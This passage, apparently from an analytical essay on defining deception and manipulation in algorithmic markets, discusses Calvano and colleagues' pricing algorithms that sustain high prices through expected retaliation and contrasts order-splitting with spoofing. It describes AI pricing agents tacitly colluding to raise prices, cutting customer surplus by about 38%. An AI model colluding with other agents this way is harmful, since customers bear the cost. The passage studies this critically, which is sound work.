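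Calvano and colleagues' sellers also had an incentive, and the looser test would find intent, at least where expected retaliation kept prices high. But they influenced each other openly, since each saw the other's real prices and customers could buy at those prices. The harm fell on the customers, whose surplus is about 38% lower at a price of 1.78 than at the competitive price. A standard built around deception would miss this harm because nobody had to mislead the customers. For pricing, a measure of the harm itself, such as regret, is more useful.

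The criteria also apply to some behaviour that most people accept. A fund that splits a large order has an incentive to hide its demand, does so deliberately and covertly, and leaves some sellers with a lower price than they would have got if they had known about that demand. But each of the fund's small orders is a genuine offer to buy, whereas a spoofer displays an offer and withdraws it when someone is about to accept.
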